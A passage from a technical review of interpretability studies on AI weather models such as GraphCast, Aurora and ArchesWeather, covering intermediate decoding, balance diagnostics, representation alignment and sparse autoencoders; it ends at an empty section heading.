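To measure the drift, they calculated how strongly each pair of channels varied together over the year, collected these covariances in a matrix Cᵢ for each layer, and compared the matrices by

Sᵢⱼ = ⟨Cᵢ, Cⱼ⟩ / (‖Cᵢ‖ ‖Cⱼ‖).

The numerator sums the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes the effect of overall size, so two layers with the same pattern of covariances score 1. In the untranslated states, similarity decreased gradually with distance between layers, and it was low or negligible between most stages of Aurora and ArchesWeather. Translation made the layers much more alike, although less so in ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues infer that most of the drift is a change of basis and that the features change less.

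They also warn that a few highly variable directions can dominate this measure and hide changes in less prominent but physically important ones. Training also pushes every translated state towards the same target, so these states would become more alike even if the early layers held different features that could be used to predict the final ones.

### How the error falls

For 48 forecasts, starting from four times of day on the 10th of each month of 2020, Beylich and colleagues compared each decoded forecast with ERA5. They expressed the error relative to persistence, which simply predicts that the weather will stay as it is:

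REᵢ = MSE(X̂ᵢ, X_true) / MSE(X_now, X_true),

where X̂ᵢ is the forecast decoded after i layers, X_now is the latest input and X_true is the ERA5 state at the forecast time. A value of 1 means that the decoded forecast is no better than persistence.

The overall error decreased with every layer in all three networks except the last layer of Aurora's first stage, which raised it slightly in every forecast. In GraphCast and Aurora, the decrease was roughly linear. Within each stage, the first layers reduced the error most and the later ones progressively less. In ArchesWeather, the final stage of four layers, where the coarse state rejoins the high-resolution one, produced a particularly large improvement.

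Some decrease is unavoidable because the last decoding is the finished forecast, but a steady decrease is more informative. Some researchers describe networks of this type as collections of short computations, any of which may change the result abruptly. Beylich and colleagues think their curves fit iterative refinement better, where each stage sets up a representation and its layers then improve it.

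The largest improvement came before the first processor layer.

| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Squared error before the processor, relative to persistence (most variables) | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with the full forecast's change, 500 hPa geopotential | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the full forecast's change, 2 m temperature | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

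No single processor layer reduced the error by as much as the encoder and decoder did. GraphCast's 30–70% is a ratio of squared errors, so in the variables' ordinary units its error is about 55–84% of persistence's. The figures for ArchesWeather are not directly comparable with those for the other two models, because persistence is much less accurate over 24 hours than over six.

The three networks improved their forecasts of different variables in a similar order. Their forecasts of sea-level pressure and 500 hPa geopotential were already much better than those of humidity at the start, and improved quickly in the first layers. Humidity forecasts improved most towards the end.

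Temperature near the ground was an exception: at the start, it was the best-predicted variable in GraphCast and the worst in the other two models. Beylich and colleagues suggest that GraphCast predicts the daily cycle better because its inputs include incoming sunlight. This explains the contrast with Aurora better than the contrast with ArchesWeather, whose 24-hour forecasts end at the same time of day as they begin, so most of the daily cycle cancels out.

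### Rossby waves before the nodes exchange information

The good scores for geopotential before the processor are surprising because mesh nodes cannot exchange information until the first processor layer. Yet for 10 March 2020, all three networks produced a recognisable train of Rossby waves at this point, with the expected changes displaced downstream of the changes over the previous time step. LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025) includes another example, for 1 April 2020, in which GraphCast produced sensible changes along a wave train in the Southern Hemisphere.

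Beylich and colleagues attribute this to the two input times and to the information that the encoder gathers around each node. GraphCast's encoder links each mesh node to all the grid points within a fixed distance, according to *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025). Those points are enough to show the direction of the pressure gradient. The inputs also include position and the time of day and year.

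A simple wave shows how much a single point can reveal. Let Φ be the departure of geopotential from its average as a wave with frequency ω passes overhead, and let Δ be the time step. For such a wave,

Φ(t+Δ) + Φ(t−Δ) = 2 cos(ωΔ) Φ(t).

If d₋ is the change over the last step and d₊ the change over the next, this becomes

d₊ = d₋ − 2[1 − cos(ωΔ)] Φ(t).

Both terms on the right-hand side can be calculated from values at the point itself. For a wave that takes five days to pass and a step of six hours, the factor in front of Φ is about 0.1, so the next change is the last change minus about a tenth of the present departure. Applying this formula separately at every point moves the whole wave downstream by the correct distance.

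The same formula accounts for another pattern on the maps. Atmospheric pressure has a 12-hour tide, which appeared in the output from GraphCast and Aurora before any processing. In six hours the tide goes through half a cycle, so its next change is exactly the reverse of its last one. ArchesWeather showed no such pattern. Its 24-hour step covers two full tidal cycles, so there is no tidal change to predict.

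A six-hour forecast can therefore get much of its skill from local information, which makes a correlation of 0.82 less remarkable. In the five-day wave, repeating the last change would give a correlation of 0.95 over six hours and 0.31 over 24 hours. These values are only a rough guide, because real weather mixes waves of many speeds with tides and developing storms. Comparing the reported correlation with that of simple extrapolation would show how much the encoder adds.

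The result is stronger evidence for Aurora than for GraphCast or ArchesWeather that the encoder and decoder do more than convert between weather fields and latent vectors. The decoders of GraphCast and ArchesWeather are trained to produce changes in the weather, so even an early decoding has to be a change. Aurora's decoder produces the full weather state, so it could have returned something close to the input, but it returned a forecast.

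### Fronts over the North Atlantic

To isolate what each layer adds, Beylich and colleagues subtracted consecutive decodings:

ΔX̂ᵢ = X̂ᵢ − X̂ᵢ₋₁.

They mapped these increments over Europe and the North Atlantic for the forecast valid at noon on 10 March 2020. GraphCast's first two layers mostly made broad, smooth corrections of up to about 300 m²/s² in 500 hPa geopotential, equivalent to moving the pressure surface by about 30 m. Layers 14 and 15 made fine-grained corrections of up to about 40 m²/s². The largest corrections to the eastward wind near the surface fell from 4.7 to 1.3 m/s.

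In the wind maps, long, narrow increments followed the fronts south of Greenland and Iceland. They appeared in the early layers, and several later layers strengthened them. Northward wind, humidity and precipitation also showed repeated corrections along fronts. Aurora showed the same pattern, as did ArchesWeather, though less clearly, because its coarser grid blurs such narrow zones.

This is a visual reading of maps for one date. Beylich and colleagues did not run a front-detection algorithm or measure how often the increments coincided with fronts, as Guillaume-Castel and colleagues did with cyclone tracks. A fairly simple next step would be to draw the fronts independently and count how often the increments coincide with them over many forecasts.

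Even a strong match would not show what the layers represent. Wind and temperature change abruptly across a front, so a forecast that puts the front slightly in the wrong place has large errors in a narrow strip. Any process that gradually reduces those errors will make long, thin corrections there, whether the model represents fronts or only applies general rules for moving air.

The later layers sharpen the front compared with earlier decodings, but it may still be less sharp than the real one. Storm Ciarán, which struck northern Europe in November 2023, had a strong warm front that curled back around its centre. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues, 2023) found that none of the machine-learning models tested captured the sharp temperature contrast across that front.

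### Large scales first

The move from broad to fine corrections holds over all 48 forecasts. Beylich and colleagues split each global map of increments into waves of different lengths, labelled by a wavenumber ℓ that roughly counts how many waves fit around the Earth. They then calculated an average wavenumber, the spectral centroid:

centroidᵢ = Σ ℓ Pᵢ(ℓ) / Σ Pᵢ(ℓ),

where Pᵢ(ℓ) is the power of the increment from layer i at wavenumber ℓ. A higher centroid means finer detail.

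| Network | 500 hPa geopotential, first to last increment | 10 m eastward wind, first to last increment |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 13 to 71 | 50 to 69 |
| Aurora | 27 to 107 | 72 to 357 |
| ArchesWeather | 12 to 25 | 18 to 37 |

For GraphCast's geopotential, the size of a typical high or low in the increments shrinks across the layers from about 1,500 km to 280 km. ArchesWeather cannot reach such fine detail, and its scale ends at wavenumber 120. The progression is smooth in GraphCast, but in Aurora it restarts within each stage and jumps back to larger scales where the network enters its coarsest grid, so the architecture clearly has some influence. GraphCast provides the cleaner evidence because all 16 layers have the same long and short links, and nothing in the design makes the early layers work on large scales.

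Beylich and colleagues suggest that the models correct large scales first because most of the variation in the atmosphere is at those scales, so this order reduces the error fastest.

The translators could produce part of this pattern themselves. Because they are trained on squared error, they tend to give smooth answers wherever a state leaves some detail uncertain. If an early layer narrows the position of a rain band to two neighbouring nodes, the answer with the lowest expected error is a weak band across both. As later layers remove the uncertainty, fine detail appears in the decoded map. The early state might already contain that detail in a form that an affine translator cannot read.

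A measurement that doesn't use translators makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers calculated the centroid directly in latent space and found the same progression in three versions of GraphCast. They link the progression to a hypothesis that the latent state moves towards the minimum of a learned energy, but an error-driven preference for large scales would predict the same order.

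### When the winds come into balance

Beylich and colleagues also tested whether the decoded maps obey geostrophic balance. Following the approach of *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023), they split the wind u into a geostrophic part u_g, calculated from the geopotential, and whatever remains. They then formed two ratios:

r_geo = ⟨|u − u_g|⟩ / ⟨|u_g|⟩,  r_div = ⟨|δ|⟩ / ⟨|ζ|⟩,

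where the angle brackets denote an average over the globe, excluding the tropics for r_geo. Here δ is the divergence, the rate at which air spreads out horizontally, and ζ is the vorticity measured relative to the rotating Earth. Both ratios are small when the flow is close to balance.

A realistic forecast needs the right amount of ageostrophic wind, the part left after subtracting the geostrophic wind, because it brings air together in storms and makes that air rise. A lower ratio is therefore not always better. The 2023 study found that Pangu-Weather's ageostrophic wind was weaker relative to its geostrophic wind than in ERA5, and that the shortfall grew during the forecast.

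The complete six-hour forecasts from GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to balance than ERA5 at most heights, and ArchesWeather's were much closer. But learned models produce smoother fields than their grids suggest, and smoothing mainly removes unbalanced motion. In *On the effective resolution of AI*, Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues propose rescaling the fields before comparing models with different amounts of detail. When Beylich and colleagues smoothed ERA5 to match each network, most of the differences disappeared.

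They then followed the 500 hPa ratios through the layers, separating features larger and smaller than about 1,000 km. At large scales, both ratios were about 0.2 or less from the earliest layers, except that ArchesWeather's r_geo started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the final stage. At smaller scales, both ratios fell by about 30% during processing. The final r_geo was close to ERA5's, but the final r_div was lower than ERA5's, so the networks had too little divergence for their vorticity.

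Beylich and colleagues conclude that large-scale balance is intrinsic to the forecast rather than a late correction. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems for GraphCast and ArchesWeather, because they forecast by adding a predicted change to the starting weather. The starting weather came from ERA5 and was already balanced, so a network that predicted no change would pass the test at every layer. Calculating the ratio for the predicted change alone would show whether the layers add balanced wind and pressure.

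If r_geo at small scales fell by 30% and finished near ERA5's value, it must have been about 1.4 times ERA5's value at the first decoding. In GraphCast, this means the first predicted change disturbed the balance of the starting weather and later layers restored it. The restoration may only reflect improving accuracy, since wind and pressure that both approach a balanced ERA5 state also approach balance with each other.

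Wavelength is only a rough guide to where balance should hold, because a large weather system can contain areas of strongly curved or accelerating flow. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) instead selects grid points where the acceleration caused by the moving air is less than a tenth of the Coriolis effect. Applying that filter to the decoded layers would exclude places where even a perfect forecast should be out of balance.

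### What a translator can add

All of these results, including those for the encoder and decoder "alone", depend on trained translators. A translator with 263,000 parameters connects the encoder to the decoder. Without it, the error was much larger at every depth, so the translator might be doing some of the forecasting itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's representations, then trained the same probes on a control task that gave each word an arbitrary label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that the language model encodes part of speech. These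 results support using affine translators, although even the linear probe learned most of the arbitrary labels.

The translators also work on one node at a time, so they cannot move information across the mesh. Nor can they multiply two quantities in the latent state, which they would need to do to calculate how fast the wind carries moisture. Belrose and colleagues add that training the translators on the network's own output, rather than on correct answers from outside, does not reward them for learning more than the network has learned.

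That argument is less reassuring for a weather network's first layers. GraphCast's final latent state contains the forecast, so a translator trained to reproduce that state from the encoder's output is trained to forecast. The formula for the passing wave is a weighted sum of the present value and the last change. If the encoder preserved those two quantities in linear form, a translator could learn the formula from the 2020 data, and Rossby waves would appear on the map even if GraphCast calculated them in much later layers. The evidence shows that the encoded state contains enough information for a good first forecast, but it does not establish Beylich and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the state already is one.

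Beylich and colleagues don't report a control with an untrained encoder, which would be useful here too. A translator would be trained to turn that encoder's output into the same final states. They also don't report a control that pairs each encoded state with a final state from a randomly chosen date, which could measure how much the translator gains from geography and average weather.

The improvement from one layer to the next is much safer to interpret. Every GraphCast layer has a translator of the same size, so the translator's capacity cannot explain why layer 10 decodes better than layer 5. The processor must have added new information to the latent state or put existing information into a form that an affine map can read.

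Overfitting is probably a minor problem. The 48 test forecasts come from the same year as the training data, and most were probably in the training set, but 1,170 global states with 40,962 nodes each give about 48 million examples. That is far more than the number of adjustable values, even allowing for the similarity of neighbouring nodes. GraphCast's own training ended with 2017, but Aurora's included 2020, according to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), so Aurora's errors may look slightly too small. Repeating the test on a later year would remove both concerns.

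The method can also miss information that is present, because a linear reading cannot detect quantities stored in a nonlinear form. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result from such a probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent. Humidity's slow improvement might therefore mean that GraphCast predicts it late, or that the early layers hold it in a form the translator cannot read. Intermediate decoding also reads only the nodes, so it misses the running state that GraphCast keeps on the links between them, which later layers can use.

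A translator may decode information that the network does not use. Belrose and colleagues tested for this in language models. They found the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, removed them from the model's hidden state, and measured how much the model's final output changed. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. They also checked that changes to the hidden state moved both outputs in similar ways.

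Beylich and colleagues did not repeat these tests. In GraphCast, a researcher could remove the direction that a translator relies on most for 500 hPa geopotential at layer 4, run the remaining 12 layers, and see whether the final forecast changes in the same way as the decoded map. If the forecast hardly changed, the translator would be reading information that GraphCast doesn't use or can recover from elsewhere.

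The decoded maps also show only the variables that GraphCast predicts. If one direction in latent space represented a front or a developing cyclone, its effects would be spread over the maps of wind, temperature and humidity, and the maps would not show that those effects came from a single feature. In a workshop presentation, Beylich and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no direct access to interpretable features. They propose finding the directions in which the latent space varies most, or training sparse autoencoders on it.

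## Directions in latent space: mid-latitude waves, and whether different models agree

Principal components are the directions in which a set of latent vectors varies most. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) presented an open-source program that computes them for GraphCast, and used it to look for directions that follow mid-latitude waves and moisture.

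They ran the small version of GraphCast, which has 1° spacing and 10,242 mesh nodes. A single six-hour forecast gives 512 numbers at every node after each of the 16 layers, almost 84 million in all. To narrow this down, the user draws a circle on a weather map, for instance around a trough, and analyses the latent vectors inside it.

### Principal components and cosine similarity

Let vₙ be the latent vector at node n and v̄ the average vector over the N nodes in the circle. The first principal component is the direction w, of length 1, that maximises

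(1/N) Σ [w · (vₙ − v̄)]²,

which is the variance of the vectors along w. Each node also has a score, w · (vₙ − v̄), which can go on a map.

Suppose there are only two channels, and four nodes from west to east have the values (−4, −2), (−2, −1), (2, 1) and (4, 2) after the average is subtracted. All four lie on one line, so w points along it and is about (0.89, 0.45). Each node's two values reduce to one score, and the scores rise from west to east (−4.5, −2.2, 2.2 and 4.5).

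Tempest and colleagues fitted the components inside the circle and then calculated the scores for the whole globe. A circle with a radius of 20° contains only about 300 nodes, so it is informative if the same direction also lines up with troughs on other continents. The choice of data matters a great deal. When researchers pooled Aurora's latent states over space, for example, the components mainly followed the seasons, according to *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*

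The program also computes cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Tempest and colleagues picked a random node in the circle and compared its vector with those of all the other nodes, using the 15 most active channels and then all 512.

Unlike principal component analysis, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the average. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but if we add 10 to every channel they become (11, 10) and (10, 11), with a similarity of 0.995. GraphCast's latent state builds up this kind of offset over the layers, which could hide real differences between nodes.

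### Troughs and moisture in GraphCast

The first case was a trough over the central United States in March 2016. After the last processor layer, the first component had a negative patch west of the trough and a positive patch east of it. Similar pairs appeared at other troughs across the northern mid-latitudes, and they reached further south where the troughs did. A blocking high was slowing most of the waves at the time, but the low south of Greenland moved east over the next 24 hours, and its pair moved with it. For a trough over the North Atlantic in June 2017, the pair tilted the other way, and the pattern around the rest of the hemisphere was weaker.

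The patches in this component may represent the predicted change in 500 hPa height. GraphCast's decoder turns the final latent state into predicted changes, and because a trough usually moves east, the 500 hPa surface falls ahead of it and rises behind it. The patches could also represent the north–south wind, because under geostrophic balance air flows from the north on the western side of a Northern Hemisphere trough and from the south on the eastern side.

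The Southern Hemisphere could help separate these explanations. Troughs move east there too, so the height changes keep their order, but the Coriolis parameter has the opposite sign, so the northerly and southerly winds swap sides of the trough. Tempest and colleagues report only that the southern pairs were much weaker.

The three channels that contributed most looked almost the same after layer 4 as after layer 16. This fits the decoded forecasts, where large scales change first. But the comparison covers only one date, and the layer-4 state had passed through a translator whose training pushes early states towards the final one.

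Cosine similarity gave mixed results. The map made from a node near the American trough showed no obvious pattern. The map made from a small circle east of Newfoundland showed a train of waves but not the American trough. Tempest and colleagues suggest that the geopotential there was not low enough. The circle contains about 26 nodes, and a different random choice among them might have produced a different map.

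For moisture, they drew the circle over the Sahel, where humid air from the Gulf of Guinea meets dry air from the Sahara. Air with about 15 g of water vapour per kilogram reached Nigeria's northern border on 2 June 2017, but only halfway up the country on 2 December 2016. On both dates, high scores on the first component extended about as far north as the moist air. The component also followed moisture over Australia and reproduced a swirl of moist air over the Atlantic. The match weakened at around 50° latitude.

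Warm air can hold more vapour, so temperature could account for much of this. The position of the moist air over Nigeria changes with the seasons, as temperature does, so the swirl is better evidence. Tempest and colleagues judged the match by eye. A simple next step would be to measure the correlation with humidity while controlling for temperature.

They also noticed that the same channels kept contributing to the first component:

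| Forecast | Centre of the circle | Top channels, largest contribution first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2016 | American trough | 464, 360, 33, 126, 30, 269 |
| 1 June 2017 | Atlantic trough | 360, 19, 30, 126, 183, 426 |
| 2 June 2017 | Sahel | 426, 172, 33, 464, 19, 183 |
| 2 December 2016 | Sahel | 183, 172, 464, 19, 426, 360 |

The Atlantic trough shares three of its six channels with the American trough but four with the moisture component from December, so the overlap between the troughs may not be specific to waves. Tempest and colleagues suggest that waves and moisture may be physically related, or that single channels respond to several unrelated things. A simpler possibility is that these channels have the largest numerical range. They would then dominate the first component almost anywhere, unless researchers rescaled all the channels first.

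Two components can use the same channels with different weights and so point in different directions, which means the lists of channels alone can't show whether the directions match. Tempest and colleagues fitted a new component for each forecast. A stricter test would apply the direction from March 2016 to other dates and check whether it identifies troughs.

They call the case studies preliminary and present the program as a way to generate hypotheses for later quantitative work. The evidence consists of maps from five forecasts, and some patterns in the maps are still unexplained, such as the often strong activity of channel 360 over most of Africa. They also did not change the latent state along any of these directions, so it is unknown whether the forecast depends on them.

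### Jet streams

No study appears to have shown that a jet stream corresponds to a direction in a forecasting network's latent space. The wave pairs come closest, because Rossby waves are meanders of the jet. But a wave pattern doesn't give the jet's latitude or strength.

There may be a reason to expect difficulty. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) argues that the displacement of a jet depends on direction and curvature as much as on amplitude, and proposes a sparse autoencoder with curved, learned activation functions to capture such nonlinear features. Suppose u(y) is the jet's wind speed at each latitude y and the whole jet moves north by a distance δ. The new profile is

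u(y − δ) = u(y) − δ u′(y) + ½ δ² u″(y) − …

For a small shift, only the δ u′ term matters. The change is then a fixed pattern multiplied by δ, and one direction could represent it. When the shift is about as large as the jet is wide, the later terms also matter and the pattern changes with δ. A linear direction might therefore track small shifts of the jet and fail for large ones. GraphCast poses a further problem because each latent vector belongs to one node, while the position of a jet is a property of many nodes together.

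### Comparing two models without matching their channels

A direction in GraphCast would be more interesting if other networks had it too. But channel 464 in GraphCast has no counterpart in Aurora, and the two networks have different numbers of channels. Craig and colleagues therefore compared which states each network represents as similar.

One way to do this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, researchers subtract the average latent vector and calculate the dot product of every pair of states. This gives a table of similarities, K̃ for one model and L̃ for the other. The score is

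CKA = ⟨K̃, L̃⟩ / (‖K̃‖ ‖L̃‖),

which has the same form as the score that compared covariances between layers. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes this as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The result is 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for tables with the same pattern. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either latent space makes no difference, as *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) notes.

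Take four states: a winter storm, a summer storm, a calm winter day and a calm summer day. Model A has two channels. The first is 2 for storms and −2 for calm days, and the second is 1 in winter and −1 in summer. Model B has only the storm channel, and model C has only the season channel. The dot products in model A are then:

| | Winter storm | Summer storm | Winter calm | Summer calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
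| Winter storm | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| Summer storm | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 |
| Winter calm | −3 | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| Summer calm | −5 | −3 | 3 | 5 |

In model B, an entry is 4 when its two states are of the same kind and −4 otherwise. The CKA of A and B is 0.97, because both group the storms together and the calm days together. The CKA of A and C is 0.24.

Model B gets 0.97 although it cannot distinguish winter from summer. A strong contrast can hide disagreement about everything else, which is one reason to look at smaller neighbourhoods. Another reason, which Craig and colleagues give in slides for a talk, is that most vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so most of the table contains little information.

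*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes global measures, which compare whole latent spaces, from local ones, which compare the surroundings of each point. A simple local measure, used in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), counts shared neighbours. Suppose the three states most similar to a January storm are those of 6, 14 and 22 January in one model and 6, 22 and 30 January in the other. Two of the three match, so the score for that storm is 0.67. The final score is the average over all states.

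Craig and colleagues used a related measure, centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA), which applies the CKA formula only to pairs of states that are close neighbours. They defined a state's close neighbours as the ten states nearest to it.

### How closely GraphCast and Aurora match

The slides give preliminary values for latent states after the last processor layer in January 2020, alongside typical results from other fields:

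| Models compared | CKNNA |
|---|---|
| Different versions of GraphCast | About 0.95 |
| GraphCast and Aurora, tropics | About 0.8 |
| GraphCast and Aurora, winter mid-latitudes | About 0.5 |
| Models of molecular structure | 0.03–0.55, up to 0.85 for similar designs |
| Language models and vision models | About 0.06–0.22 |

GraphCast passes messages along a mesh and Aurora uses attention, so even 0.5 is fairly high by these standards. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared models of crystals using ordinary CKA. Two message-passing models scored above 0.8 with each other, while a transformer scored below 0.4 with each of the three message-passing models tested. CKA and CKNNA values are not interchangeable, but the crystal results show that networks in the same field can differ a good deal internally.

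Craig and colleagues also compared errors in five-day forecasts of 500 hPa geopotential. The errors of AI models seemed to correlate more closely with each other than with those of physical models. Craig and colleagues take both results as signs that AI models share a description of the atmosphere.

Two models can score high in the tropics because they group the same weather states together, yet still respond to those states differently. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) inserted temperature data into forecasts and measured how much other variables improved. At 2°N, the error in Aurora's eastward wind at 500 hPa fell by about 52%, while GraphCast's wind forecast got worse.

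### Could shared data explain the match?

Both networks were trained on ERA5. The version of Aurora that Beylich and colleagues decoded and one of their versions of GraphCast were then fine-tuned on data from ECMWF's physical model. Shared data could produce a high CKNNA in at least three ways, even if the networks had not learned the same laws.

Some of this agreement may arise because the networks receive the same weather data. Conditions at noon resemble those at 6 p.m., and conditions at one node resemble those at neighboring nodes. Any encoder that roughly preserves its input will keep such states close together, even with random weights. Calculating CKNNA between each network and the raw ERA5 fields, and between two untrained networks, would show how much of the 0.5 or 0.8 comes from the shared input. Leaving out pairs that are close in time or space would be another useful control.

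They also have nearly the same target. After the last layer, each latent state has to contain an accurate six-hour forecast, so two good networks should agree to some extent about which forecasts are alike. The remaining difference in target might also explain part of the regional difference. GraphCast's decoder has to produce the change in the weather, whereas Aurora's has to produce the complete new state. In a mid-latitude winter, similar weather can be followed by quite different changes, so the latent states might have different neighbours in the two networks even if the networks agree about the atmosphere.

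Finally, networks can share faults, such as the missing butterfly effect that Selz and Craig attributed to training data. Training to reduce squared error also smooths forecasts, which could make the errors of AI models more alike than those of physical models.

Shared data is therefore a plausible explanation for much of the match, and the preliminary values cannot rule it out. Shared physics is also possible, because the weather in ERA5 largely obeys physical laws and a network may learn them from it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one design on different reanalyses and on climate simulations with altered physics. The case for shared physics would be much stronger if alignment stayed high when only the data changed but fell when the physical laws changed.

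### Latent vectors as particles

Craig and colleagues go further and propose what the shared laws might look like. Their argument starts from the fact that each processor layer adds an increment to the latent state. If there were very many layers with very small increments, the sequence would become a differential equation,

dXₙ/ds = v(X₁, …, X_N, s),

where Xₙ is the latent vector at node n and s measures depth in the network, not time in the atmosphere. GraphCast has only 16 layers, so this is an idealisation.

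They then treat each latent vector as the position of a particle. The mesh nodes stay fixed on the Earth while the particles move through latent space, which has 512 dimensions in GraphCast. All the particles follow the same rule, but each one's motion depends on the others. Craig and colleagues compare this to a plasma without collisions, where every particle responds to the combined effect of many distant ones. The mathematics is rigorous for some toy models, but it fits GraphCast less naturally because each node receives messages only along its mesh links, not from every other node.

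The boldest step is that the particles move so as to lower a learned energy as quickly as possible. Craig and colleagues write this energy as

F = ∫∫ W(X, X′) dα dα′ + ∫ V(X) dα + ∫ α log α dα,

where α is the density of particles in latent space. W is an energy for each pair of particles, V depends on a single particle's position, and the last term rises when particles crowd together. The name for motion of this kind is gradient flow. The processor would start from the encoder's rough state and move downhill, and the forecast would be the state near the bottom.

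Craig and colleagues derive an energy from the differential equation by assuming that training favours a direct path from the first latent state to the last. They mark this step as "not rigorous" in their slides.

They measured a progression from large to small scales in both GraphCast and Aurora, and consider it consistent with gradient flow. A simple energy function shows how gradient flow could produce this progression. With F = ½k(X − X*)², each layer moves X towards the minimum X* by k times the remaining distance. Suppose the large-scale part of the state starts 10 units away with k = 0.5, and the small-scale part starts 1 unit away with k = 0.1. The first layer moves them by 5 and 0.1 units. The eighth layer moves them by 0.039 and 0.048 units, so the small scales now change more.

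But that order comes from the chosen values of k, not from gradient flow itself. Heat spreading through a metal bar is also a gradient flow, in which the finest variations disappear first. Craig and colleagues also hypothesize that the largest increments belong to the largest scales. We would expect the same from training on squared error, without assuming any energy.

Nobody has yet written down F for a real network, and Craig and colleagues list its dependence on the latent coordinates as an open question. If every state reached the same single minimum, the forecast would be the same every day, so the energy would have to have many minima, or the flow would have to stop before reaching a minimum.

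Gradient flow does make a prediction that researchers could test without knowing F. If v points downhill on an energy surface, its derivatives must be symmetric:

∂vₐ/∂X_b = ∂v_b/∂Xₐ

for every pair of latent coordinates a and b. A steady rotation breaks this rule, since nothing can go downhill all the way around a circle and arrive back where it started. GraphCast's layers do change the basis of the latent space as they go, so the test would have to separate those changes from the forecast itself. The answer could also depend on how researchers scale the coordinates, and GraphCast's layers have separate weights, so the test might find a different energy in each layer instead of one for the whole processor.

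## Sparse autoencoders on GraphCast: which atmospheric features appear

Principal components must be at right angles to one another, so GraphCast's 512 channels allow at most 512 of them. A network can store more than 512 patterns if few of them occur at the same place and time. In December 2025, MacMillan and Ouellette looked for such patterns with a sparse autoencoder, which learns thousands of directions but describes each latent vector with only a few of them.

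### Why single channels are hard to read

Suppose a network has two channels but three patterns to store: storms, desert heat and polar cold. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. A value of −0.5 in channel 1 could then mean desert heat or polar cold. Interpretability researchers call such a channel polysemantic. Reading both channels removes the ambiguity, since only desert heat has the direction (−0.5, 0.87).

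This way of storing patterns is called superposition. It fails when many patterns are active together. For example, desert heat plus polar cold would give (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of a storm. Superposition should suit weather fairly well, because patterns like these two don't occur in the same place. It also requires patterns to combine by addition. *Beyond Linear Superposition* disputes that assumption, based on tests on another forecasting model, SONNY.

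### Rebuilding 512 numbers from 32 directions

The autoencoder takes the latent vector v at one mesh node and computes

α = TopK[W_enc(v − b)],  v̂ = b + Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ.

The matrix W_enc gives the vector a score for each of 4,096 features, and b is a constant offset that all nodes share. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining score is an activation αⱼ, which multiplies its feature's direction dⱼ, a list of 512 numbers. Adding up the results gives the reconstruction v̂.

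In the two-channel example, W_enc holds the three directions, b is zero, and TopK keeps only the highest score. The vector (−0.5, 0.87) scores −0.5 for storms, 1 for desert heat and −0.5 for polar cold. TopK therefore keeps desert heat, and the reconstruction, 1 × (−0.5, 0.87), equals the original vector.

Every direction has length 1. Without this constraint, doubling a direction's length and halving its activations would leave v̂ unchanged, so the size of an activation would mean little.

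Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the reconstruction error. A feature that never reaches the top 32 contributes nothing to v̂, so training has no way to improve it. MacMillan and Ouellette count a feature as dead if it has not fired for five million vectors, and they add a second term to the loss to revive it:

L = MSE(v, v̂) + (1/32) MSE(v − v̂, ṽ).

Here ṽ is an attempt to rebuild the leftover error, v − v̂, from 512 of the dead features.

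The autoencoder uses no weather labels and processes each node separately, so if a feature's activations form a storm-shaped patch on a map, that shape comes from GraphCast's latent vectors. If all 4,096 features fired equally often, each would be active at about 320 of the 40,962 nodes at any time.

### The data and the choice of 32

MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one six-hour step from ERA5 states spaced six hours apart, covering 40 years from 1979. This gave 2.39 billion vectors per layer, and they focused on layer 8, halfway through the processor. They left out the states on the links between nodes, which would have needed about ten times as much storage.

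They trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features, of which 16 to 256 were active per vector. Using fewer active features makes each vector easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate. For each dictionary size, the error followed an approximate power law in k, the number of active features, so every doubling of k cut the error by roughly the same percentage. No value of k therefore stands out as the true number of patterns at a node, and the choice of 32 is a compromise between readability and accuracy.

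When few features were active, a larger dictionary did not measurably reduce the error, possibly because many of its features were still dead. The error leveled off only with at least 20 years of weather data.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that v̂ keeps the information needed for the forecast. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in language models by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the predictions became. MacMillan and Ouellette do not report this test for GraphCast.

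### What the features follow

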